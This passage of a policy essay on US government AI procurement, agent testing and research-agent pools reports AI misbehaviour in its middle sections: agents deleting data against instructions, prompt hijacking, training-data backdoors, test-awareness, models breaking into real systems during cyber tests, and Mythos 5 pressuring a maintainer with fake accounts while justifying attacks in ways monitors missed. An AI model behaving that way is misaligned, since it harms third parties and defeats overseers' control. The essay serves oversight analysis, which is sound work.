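Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies may end a contract "for default", when the contractor hasn't done what it promised, or "for convenience", when the government no longer wants the work. The order also covers subcontractors, which matters because the Pentagon told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not have dealt with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor.

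The memorandum does not define a "pattern". A company that cut off a service twice during operations would surely qualify. A company that holds out for a restriction during negotiations and then keeps to whatever it signs should not, but an agency head who wanted to drop it could try to argue otherwise. Ending a contract is still a much milder step than labelling a company a security risk. If officials had only ended the contract in February, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business but avoided the label, which led more than a hundred other customers to contact the company with doubts about working with it.

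Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where they need a supplier for national security. Permitted reasons include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology. By allowing waivers, Trump acknowledged that some suppliers may be hard to replace, but he did not specify whether an agency may renew a waiver. If renewal is allowed, a waiver could continue indefinitely. Otherwise, the agency has at most a year to find and test a replacement and move its work to the new system, which is tight for classified work.

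### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws on surveillance and weapons, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. The dispute was over who sets the limits on the model's use. The Pentagon did not say that it wanted the disputed uses, and its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

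Reliability adds to this case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their bans. This would be useless to a commander with a few minutes to stop incoming missiles. Even if Anthropic approved every request, the commander would have to plan for a refusal. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. But the question alone understandably worried a customer at war. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this kind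 of uncertainty.

Anthropic argues first that a company is ordinarily free to decline a sale. It did not ask the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Anthropic also argues that a developer knows things about its model that a customer does not. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, could gather more information on Americans than the user intended.

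The weak point in this argument is that the Pentagon also tests the model, using tasks much closer to its own operations, which Anthropic cannot see. If reliability were the only concern, the sides could agree on a test and lift the ban once a model passed it. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency that lawfully holds millions of scattered records might use agents to assemble them into a file on every citizen. No reliability test would resolve that objection. The objection is serious, but it is better settled in Congress than in a supply contract, since another supplier can leave the restriction out.

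Anthropic's knowledge is most useful to the Pentagon if the company can speak freely about what its model does badly. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier in that position has a reason to play down its doubts, which is dangerous for a customer that relies on it to say when the model will fail. The Pentagon can make the final decision on lawful use without punishing a company for objecting. It can listen to the objections, run its own tests, and buy from another supplier if the company still won't sell on acceptable terms.

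### Would several suppliers solve the problem?

A military can switch to another supplier only if that supplier has a model good enough for the job. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". One aim of NSPM-11 was to end reliance on a single supplier.

Switching models is quick for simple uses. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's post, presumably because staff who use a chatbot to summarise documents can use a different one the next day. One of Anthropic's partners also moved a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. A model that a contractor has built into a larger product is much harder to replace. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced re-engineering what they sell to the government and did not always know which rules applied to work done with Claude's help.

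Security approval slows the change further. ChatGPT's delay in reaching GenAI.mil was at least 180 days, the time the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. If a replacement had to go through the same process, an office could have lost Claude before it had anything else to use.

As a rough illustration, suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of stopping supply in a given year. A military that depends on one supplier has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole supply. With three suppliers that decide independently, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 27 per cent, so some offices will have to switch more often. The chance of losing all three is higher if the suppliers are not independent. They may all object to the same contract term or run on the same company's cloud, so one dispute or fault could stop all three.

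Having several suppliers also doesn't help much when one of them has a model that the others cannot match. In April, weeks after calling Anthropic a security risk, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it. The government may have had sound reasons to want Mythos, but its interest shows how quickly dependence on one supplier can return when that supplier pulls ahead.

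Having several suppliers also does not reduce the opacity that troubled the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude's competitors are equally opaque. Comparing answers from different models can expose some faults, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

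Open-weight models give the government more control. Nobody can withdraw a copy it already holds, and its engineers can retrain the model to remove unwanted refusals. But these models are somewhat less capable, and the government still depends on a developer for the next version unless it can train one itself. A practical arrangement for a critical system would be to use the best available model, keep a second supplier's model approved and connected to the same data, and hold an open-weight model in reserve. Staff would also need to practise switching between them, since an untried backup may fail when they need it.

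## Testing agents and keeping officials accountable for them

A second supplier is little use to a government that can't tell whether either supplier's agent is fit for the job. Engineers have long experience of testing ordinary software, and they can read its rules and trace what each one does. They still miss some errors, such as the timing error in a Patriot missile battery that let a Scud through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. But engineers can find an error like that in a particular piece of code and correct it. Nobody can read an AI model this way, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of up to trillions of learned numbers.

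A chatbot is as opaque as an agent, but a person normally reads its answer before acting on it. Suppose an army depot uses an agent to keep its trucks supplied with spare parts. The agent reads requests from units, checks the stock records and places orders, so it can spend money and change records before anyone checks its work. If it misreads a part number, the depot receives 400 of the wrong brake pads.

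### How agents go wrong

Some failures are plain misbehaviour. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, describes an agent from the startup Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 even though its user had told it not to. In another case, a director of alignment at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her inbox.

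Outsiders can also mislead an agent by planting instructions in what it reads, which security specialists call hijacking. An email to the depot could include an instruction to forward the stock list, and the agent might comply because models can't reliably distinguish the data they should read from the instructions they should follow.

An attacker may compromise a model before anyone buys it by poisoning its training data. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents gave models with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour. Frontier models are far larger, so the result may not apply to them. But in 2025 a lone researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by altering public code that its developer later collected for training. A government that keeps an open-weight model in reserve therefore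 has to test that model too, even if it has firm control of the machines the model runs on.

The hardest failures to test for come from misalignment, when a system pursues something other than what its users intended. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on national security, gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin in a game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. During training, nobody could have told whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or to run to the right.

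CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability usually means an unreliable system makes fewer mistakes, but it may make a misaligned system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. If training rewarded the depot's agent for short waiting times, it might learn to mark requests as fulfilled when no part had arrived. A more capable agent would do this in ways that were harder to notice.

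CNAS also argues that misalignment may be more likely in military and intelligence work, because war produces situations that training did not cover and opponents try to create more of them. Developers mostly train models to be honest and helpful, but an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds secrets from some users and helps to deceive an enemy without deceiving its own side. When CNAS published the paper in March 2026, it conceded that researchers had seen the worst behaviour in contrived experiments and that models in real use had behaved better.

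### From the first test to the off switch

An agency can start by testing the agent on the work it will do. A parts depot, for example, could collect several hundred old requests for which it knows the right outcome, including some with misspelt part numbers and some from two units competing for the last gearbox. It could add some emails with planted instructions. It would then score the agent on what it did, such as the orders it placed and the records it changed, and not on how well it explained them.

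It takes many tests to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each request, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. After 300 tests without a serious error, the depot can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. At 2,000 requests a week, that could still mean about 20 serious errors a week. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the depot would need about 3,000 tests without a serious error.

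This arithmetic also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. If it doesn't, running more tests of the same kind does not fix the problem. CNAS reports that in over 80 per cent of some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be being tested, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

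Since testing can't rule out every error, the depot also has to limit the damage an error can do. It could let the agent read all the stock records but change only its own orders, hold any order above $500 for a person to approve, and block email to unknown addresses. The ordering and email systems should enforce these limits, because the agent might ignore them if they were only written in its instructions. As agents improve, managers will want to loosen the limits so that an agent can order an engine over the weekend without waiting until Monday for approval.

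CNAS recommends testing the limits with exercises that assume the model is misaligned. A team of people gets the same access as the agent and tries to do harm without setting off an alarm. If the team can empty the depot's budget, the controls are too weak, whether or not the model is misaligned.

Once the agent is in use, staff need a record of its actions and of the data leaving the network. They can also monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. CNAS warns agencies not to reject a model just because this reasoning contains an intention to cheat. Developers who want to pass the test could train the model to stop writing down such intentions, and the agency would lose a useful warning without getting a better-behaved model.

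Someone needs the authority to stop the agent, cancel its passwords at once, preserve the records and warn anyone affected. That person should repeat the tests before switching the agent back on.

### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026 several organisations found that their tests had not been properly contained. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth in September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

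Claude therefore had some reason to treat its targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models.

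Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident dated from January, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 426 years to read those 9.2 million. Anthropic used Claude instead, which was practical but meant that one Claude model was checking others. It would have been far easier to check before the tests began whether the machines could reach the internet.

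Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, so the weak test environments and the behaviour were not limited to one developer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in July, this time without any misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its normal practice then, and had turned off some of their safety filters to see what they could do. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no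 real-world harm.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the problem was contained roughly an hour after it was discovered. Agents had taken unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, so the other models apparently took unsanctioned action in one of their 79 runs.

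AISI has since tightened its security, sandboxing (walling a program off from other systems) and monitoring. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This makes realistic tests harder to build. If the environment is connected to the outside world, the agent may attack someone, but if it is obviously cut off, the agent may recognise the test and behave better than usual. CNAS wants the government to pay for closed environments that closely imitate national security systems, which would reduce both problems but be expensive.

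### Replaying the AISI incident

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. The model might have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with more and more evidence that the maintainer was real.

When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can work with, an agent's software replaces the earlier work with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 facts that Mythos 5 could have come across earlier, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue the task, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules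 and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. People normally put such a rule in the instructions, not in a summary of past work, so a real prohibition might work better.

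Other models did this too. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test.

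An agency therefore learns little by asking a model whether it would respect a limit, and has to watch the model work. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because the models considered possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 also often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the target was simulated. In one case, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and saw this as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

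A monitor that reads these justifications may accept them. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that, according to Anthropic's analysis, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attacks in its incidents for this reason. Unusual data transfers look the same whatever the model has written about them, and such transfers alerted AISI's security team in July.

The researchers advise treating bad behaviour in a suspected simulation as important evidence. This seems right, because the original attack was on a real person and some models state that they are in a simulation even in ordinary use. One objection to the replay is that its targets were simulated, so a model that recognised this and attacked anyway did nothing wrong. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

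### How far to trust a developer's safety case

An agency can test an agent on its own tasks, but it knows much less than the developer about how the model was made. Developers can offer a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a case. Its claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report lists as a limitation that Anthropic may have underestimated covert capabilities.

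The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A customer who relied on the previous report would therefore have been relying on a flawed safeguard.

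In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

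METR described its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much fuller access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that models speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

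For a government, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that judgement may not hold for the next version, which the agency will want because it is more capable. A low risk of catastrophe is also no evidence that an agent will handle the depot's brake pads correctly. An agency can use a safety case to decide where to look for problems, but it still has to run its own tests, and it should pay for outside reviews that the developer cannot veto. Developers will sometimes give outsiders access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of the agents they use internally.

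### Orders on testing and weapons

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered officials to write standard methods for testing AI in national security by 3 October 2026. Congress had already required much of this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Under the act, the Pentagon must develop a standard framework for assessing models, and the intelligence agencies must set standards for testing them before purchase, including commercial models for classified networks. The overlap is useful because a later president could withdraw the memorandum but would need Congress to repeal the act.

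Trump also ordered an update, due on 3 September, of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review many proposed weapons. It was written for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and it explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that breaks into an enemy's network. It probably also doesn't apply to an agent that only recommends targets to a person, even if that person has ten seconds to agree. A revision that covered agents would have to specify how much time and information a person needs for their approval to count as human judgement.

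The agencies' known public steps since June, such as the Pentagon's guidance on AI-written software, do not replace either document. Outsiders cannot judge any new rules on human control until they can read them.

### Who answers for the result

NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for what their AI systems do. Holding them accountable requires knowing where AI was used. The British Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, according to a freedom of information response reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

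The Ministry of Defence has clear lines of responsibility on paper. In 2024 it published JSP 936, which it describes as its principal framework for safe and responsible AI. Each of the ministry's component organisations then named a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it follows the policy, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

Records of which papers used a model, and for what purpose, help a ministry trace a mistake beyond the paper where it was found. If a model invents a figure in a paper on ammunition stocks, the official who signed it can correct that paper. Without records, nobody can find the other papers that used the same model for the same purpose, and the senior officer cannot tell whether the official was careless or the tool is faulty. There is a case for leaving the checking to individuals, since the official who signs a paper has always answered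 for its contents, and a central register of every request to shorten a paragraph would waste time. Parts of the ministry may keep records locally, but then somebody has to collect them after each mistake.

A sensible compromise would be to record AI use only when the AI supplied facts or analysis for a decision, and to include the model's version and the name of the person who checked its output. This is easier with agents than with chatbots, since agent software can log each step automatically. The person checking also needs enough time to read the work. An official who gets an hour to approve 60 drafts has one minute for each and will approve most of them unread.

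### Does assurance slow adoption?

Testing takes time, and security testing was part of the reason ChatGPT arrived late on GenAI.mil. CNAS reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than using imperfectly aligned models.

Mahmood argues the opposite, that better security would speed up adoption. He quotes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's standards body for AI, which found that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use. CAISI writes standards and Mahmood was campaigning for them, so neither is neutral about whether they are needed. A standard also may not remove the fear of agents, because some offices may simply dislike change.

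GenAI.mil is evidence against the strong form of Mahmood's claim, because it reached two million weekly users before NSPM-11's standard testing methods were due. But many of its popular agents only write drafts, which people can check before using. The claim is more convincing for agents that can spend money or alter records, because a manager who cannot estimate the damage they might do has good reason to refuse them.

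A rough calculation shows why an agent's permissions determine whether a long test is worthwhile. Suppose an agent saves 1,000 staff hours a week, and three months of testing would prevent a failure that otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The delay gives up 13,000 hours of savings. If the failure would only put a drafting agent out of use for a year, the expected loss is 10 per cent of 52,000 hours, or 5,200, so the office should skip the long test. If the agent can corrupt pay records that would take 500,000 hours to repair, the expected loss is 50,000 hours, so the office should run it. Agencies could therefore release drafting agents quickly and save their scarce testers for agents with wider permissions.

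## The case for government pools of research agents

The agents on GenAI.mil mostly speed up work that staff already know how to do. A government could also give agents problems that nobody has solved. In a research pool, thousands of agents share a large block of compute, propose solutions and test them. The pool may be worth its cost even if nearly all the attempts fail, as long as each attempt costs little and a test can pick out the few that work.

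In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, proposed a pool of research agents for the US government. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they called it an "AI Factory for Defense Science".

### The Los Alamos proposal

The factory would have enough compute to run large numbers of agents built on frontier models, and the authors expected nearly every part of the national laboratories to use it. They had in mind problems that need experts from several fields but have solutions that are easy to check. Their examples were designing shaped charges (explosives that concentrate their force in one direction), finding algorithms that break codes, and identifying undersea vehicles.

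Generous and colleagues argued that nobody can say in advance what such a pool would find. American scientists could once judge what a rival might discover from the progress of their own research, because both sides relied on human experts. AI makes their own progress a poor guide. For example, between 1994 and 2016 the best predictions of the shapes of the most complex proteins improved from about 14 to 32 per cent accuracy. At that rate, they would have approached the accuracy of laboratory measurements in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold got there within a few years. Generous and colleagues wrote that "we have no theory" of what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer could discover, so the country has to try it and see.

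This is a good argument for a trial, but it doesn't show how large the trial should be. A laboratory could begin with 1,000 agents, then try 10,000, and keep expanding the pool as long as the extra agents find things.

The second purpose of the factory is to warn the government of what rivals could discover. If American agents find a weakness in a code, another country's agents may find it too, and the government can start replacing the code before anyone uses the weakness. Generous and colleagues guessed that adversaries already use agents, or soon will, to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of military "breakthroughs" a week. They gave no evidence, and they presumably meant candidate ideas rather than real breakthroughs. A pool is better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out, because a rival with a different model might find one that 100,000 agents missed.

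Los Alamos would be a natural home for the factory, so its staff are not neutral about whether the country needs one. The laboratory is getting more compute whether or not the factory is built. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, has announced two supercomputers there that will run agents as well as conventional simulations, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA 2026). They are part of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The department is already using agents across its laboratories, as Dille (2026) reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*.

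### What a success costs

Generous and colleagues compared agents with a team of six experts looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Each expert costs $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, so each idea costs $1.44 million (6 × 12 × $20,000). They estimated that agents could produce and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about $0.30 each.

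Most of these ideas will be worse than the team's, so the price of an idea is not a fair comparison. Let *c* be the cost of producing an idea, *v* the cost of checking it, and *p* the chance that it works. On average it takes 1/*p* ideas to get one that works, so the expected cost per success is

(*c* + *v*) / *p*

The agents break even with the team when this cost is the same for both, which happens when

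*p*(agents) / *p*(team) = ($0.30 + *v*) / ($1,440,000 + *v*)

| Cost of checking one idea | Agents break even at this fraction of the team's success chance | Agents' cost per success if 1 idea in 100,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Free | about one 4.8-millionth | $30,000 |
| $100 | about one 14,000th | $10 million |
| $10,000 | about one 145th | $1 billion |

Suppose one in ten of the team's ideas works, so each success costs the team a little over $14 million. If one in 100,000 of the agents' ideas works, a success from the agents costs far less than that when checking is free, and still somewhat less when each check costs $100. When each check costs $10,000, it costs about 70 times as much as a success from the team.

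When each check costs $100, checking takes more than 99 per cent of the pool's budget, so a success would cost almost as much even if tokens were free. A government that wants a research pool should therefore invest early in better tests, such as simulators that its scientists have compared with real measurements.

### When most passes are false

A cheap test also gives some wrong results. Suppose again that one idea in 100,000 works, and that the test passes every good idea but also passes one bad idea in 1,000. Out of 100,000 ideas, it will pass the good one and about 100 bad ones, so only about 1 per cent of the ideas that pass will work. For half of them to work, the test could pass only about one bad idea in 100,000.

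Even so, a test like this can save a lot of money. If experts spend $10,000 checking each of the 101 ideas that passed, finding each success costs about $1 million, compared with $1 billion for checking all 100,000.

The calculation assumes that bad ideas pass the test by luck. But agents that keep adjusting their ideas until they pass will tend to exploit loopholes in the test, for example with a factoring method that works only on the numbers in the test set. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), wrote that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. If the test wrongly passed one bad idea in 100, experts would have to check about 1,000 ideas, and a success would cost about $10 million.

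### Two results from 2026

Anthropic has run the closest thing to a trial of the codebreaking example. The target was HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), agents running Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

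The project took about 60 hours, including checking, and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The result was easy to check because anyone could run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key.

OpenAI's result came from a much larger pool. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took the agents 88 hours, and it took another 17 hours to translate it into a form that could be verified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical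 argument.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers counts 240,000 tokens as a person's working day, which makes this about 2,400 years of thinking. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The two results support the claim that agents can find things experts have missed. But they came from long, coordinated efforts, while the Los Alamos calculation was based on a great many ideas at 30 cents each. If a serious attempt costs $100,000 and checking is free, agents must be at least about one-fourteenth as likely to succeed as the team to break even. They clearly meet that threshold on some problems, and a pool makes sense for those even if it can't fund 100,000 separate attempts.

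Neither result shows how often agents fail. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when that problem looked most promising. It also started the project after hearing rumours that two of the problems had been solved. OpenAI later realised that the rumours were about work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on a similar problem, and said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen that work. A government pool working on a secret problem would rarely get a hint that a solution was within reach.

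OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October is a better guide to the success rate. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, notes that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems, far better than one in 100,000. However, not every family is a full solution, and manuscripts without a machine-checked proof may contain errors.

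### What takes people time to check

Anthropic also used Claude to look for attacks on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. In a week, the agents found a faster attack on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Nobody could test the attack by running it, because it would still take far too long. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

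At the Los Alamos salaries, that check would cost about $40,000. If a pool's cheap test passed 101 such attacks and only one was real, checking them all would take one researcher about 17 years. A government could hire more cryptographers, but the pool would have to compete for them with every other agency that wants to check AI results.

Lean can take over much of this work for mathematics. But, as Green pointed out, it can only confirm the theorem someone has written down. A proof that a code is secure is of little use if the theorem covers only attackers with less computing power than real ones have. An expert still has to read the theorem's statement, though this is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

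### Problems that need experiments

Many defence problems also need physical tests. DeBardeleben, who also works at Los Alamos, gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to measure only two. Ten times as many agents might help it pick better candidates, but it could still measure only two.

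Two of the three examples in the Los Alamos proposal have this difficulty, while the third, codebreaking, fits the economics much better. A simulation can cheaply reject a poor shaped charge, but engineers will want to detonate a good one before they rely on it. A method for identifying undersea vehicles needs recordings from real seas, preferably of the submarines it is meant to identify.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories used AI and supercomputers to help design Aires Tide, a test vehicle made partly by 3D printing. It still needed physical tests, and in May 2026 scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. According to NNSA's June 2026 announcement, the work was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The announcement does not separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, so these figures are of little use for estimating what agents alone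 would save.

DeBardeleben says that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, though he accepts that better agents will make experiments cheaper too, by planning them well and getting more out of each measurement. He therefore thinks the amount of work a model produces is a poor indicator of a laboratory's scientific capacity.

### Many copies of one model

The cost formula gives an average over many problems. It doesn't give the chance of solving a particular one, because attempts by the same model are not independent. If each of 100,000 attempts had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

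1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

But copies of one model share the same training and many blind spots. Suppose the model has no chance on nine problems in ten, and a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt on the tenth. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that 100,000 attempts will solve a given problem falls to about 10 per cent. More attempts would barely help, because the pool would already find about ten solutions to each problem the model can solve, where one would be enough.

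Anthropic's work on AES included a failure of this kind. At first Claude would not work on the problem because it thought no better attack on such a heavily studied code was possible. Another thousand runs with the same instructions would probably have ended the same way. A researcher then told Claude that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude rewrote its agents' instructions to call for new ideas, and the agents began to find some.

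Copies of a model sometimes disagree in useful ways. In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. OpenAI encouraged such differences by asking some groups of agents to prove that a smooth flow never breaks down and others to prove that it can. It later shared the most useful findings between groups.

Using several companies' models should help too, unless the models share blind spots. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which a system generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped getting further from its starting point. A pool's managers should watch for this and change the model, the method or the problem when it happens.

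### Does the government need a pool of its own?

Anthropic and OpenAI found these results without a government pool. DeBardeleben concedes that a national laboratory has no special advantage when a problem needs only computing and public information. But the nuclear weapons laboratories have classified data that nobody can assemble elsewhere, so they could work on problems that companies cannot.

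The warning purpose is harder to judge, because companies have been warning the government themselves. On 16 November, Anthropic gave the US government and independent cryptographers drafts of research on two encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company's unreleased models had found a quantum attack that is faster in theory but far too slow to threaten real systems. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US cybersecurity bodies, including the NSA, announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

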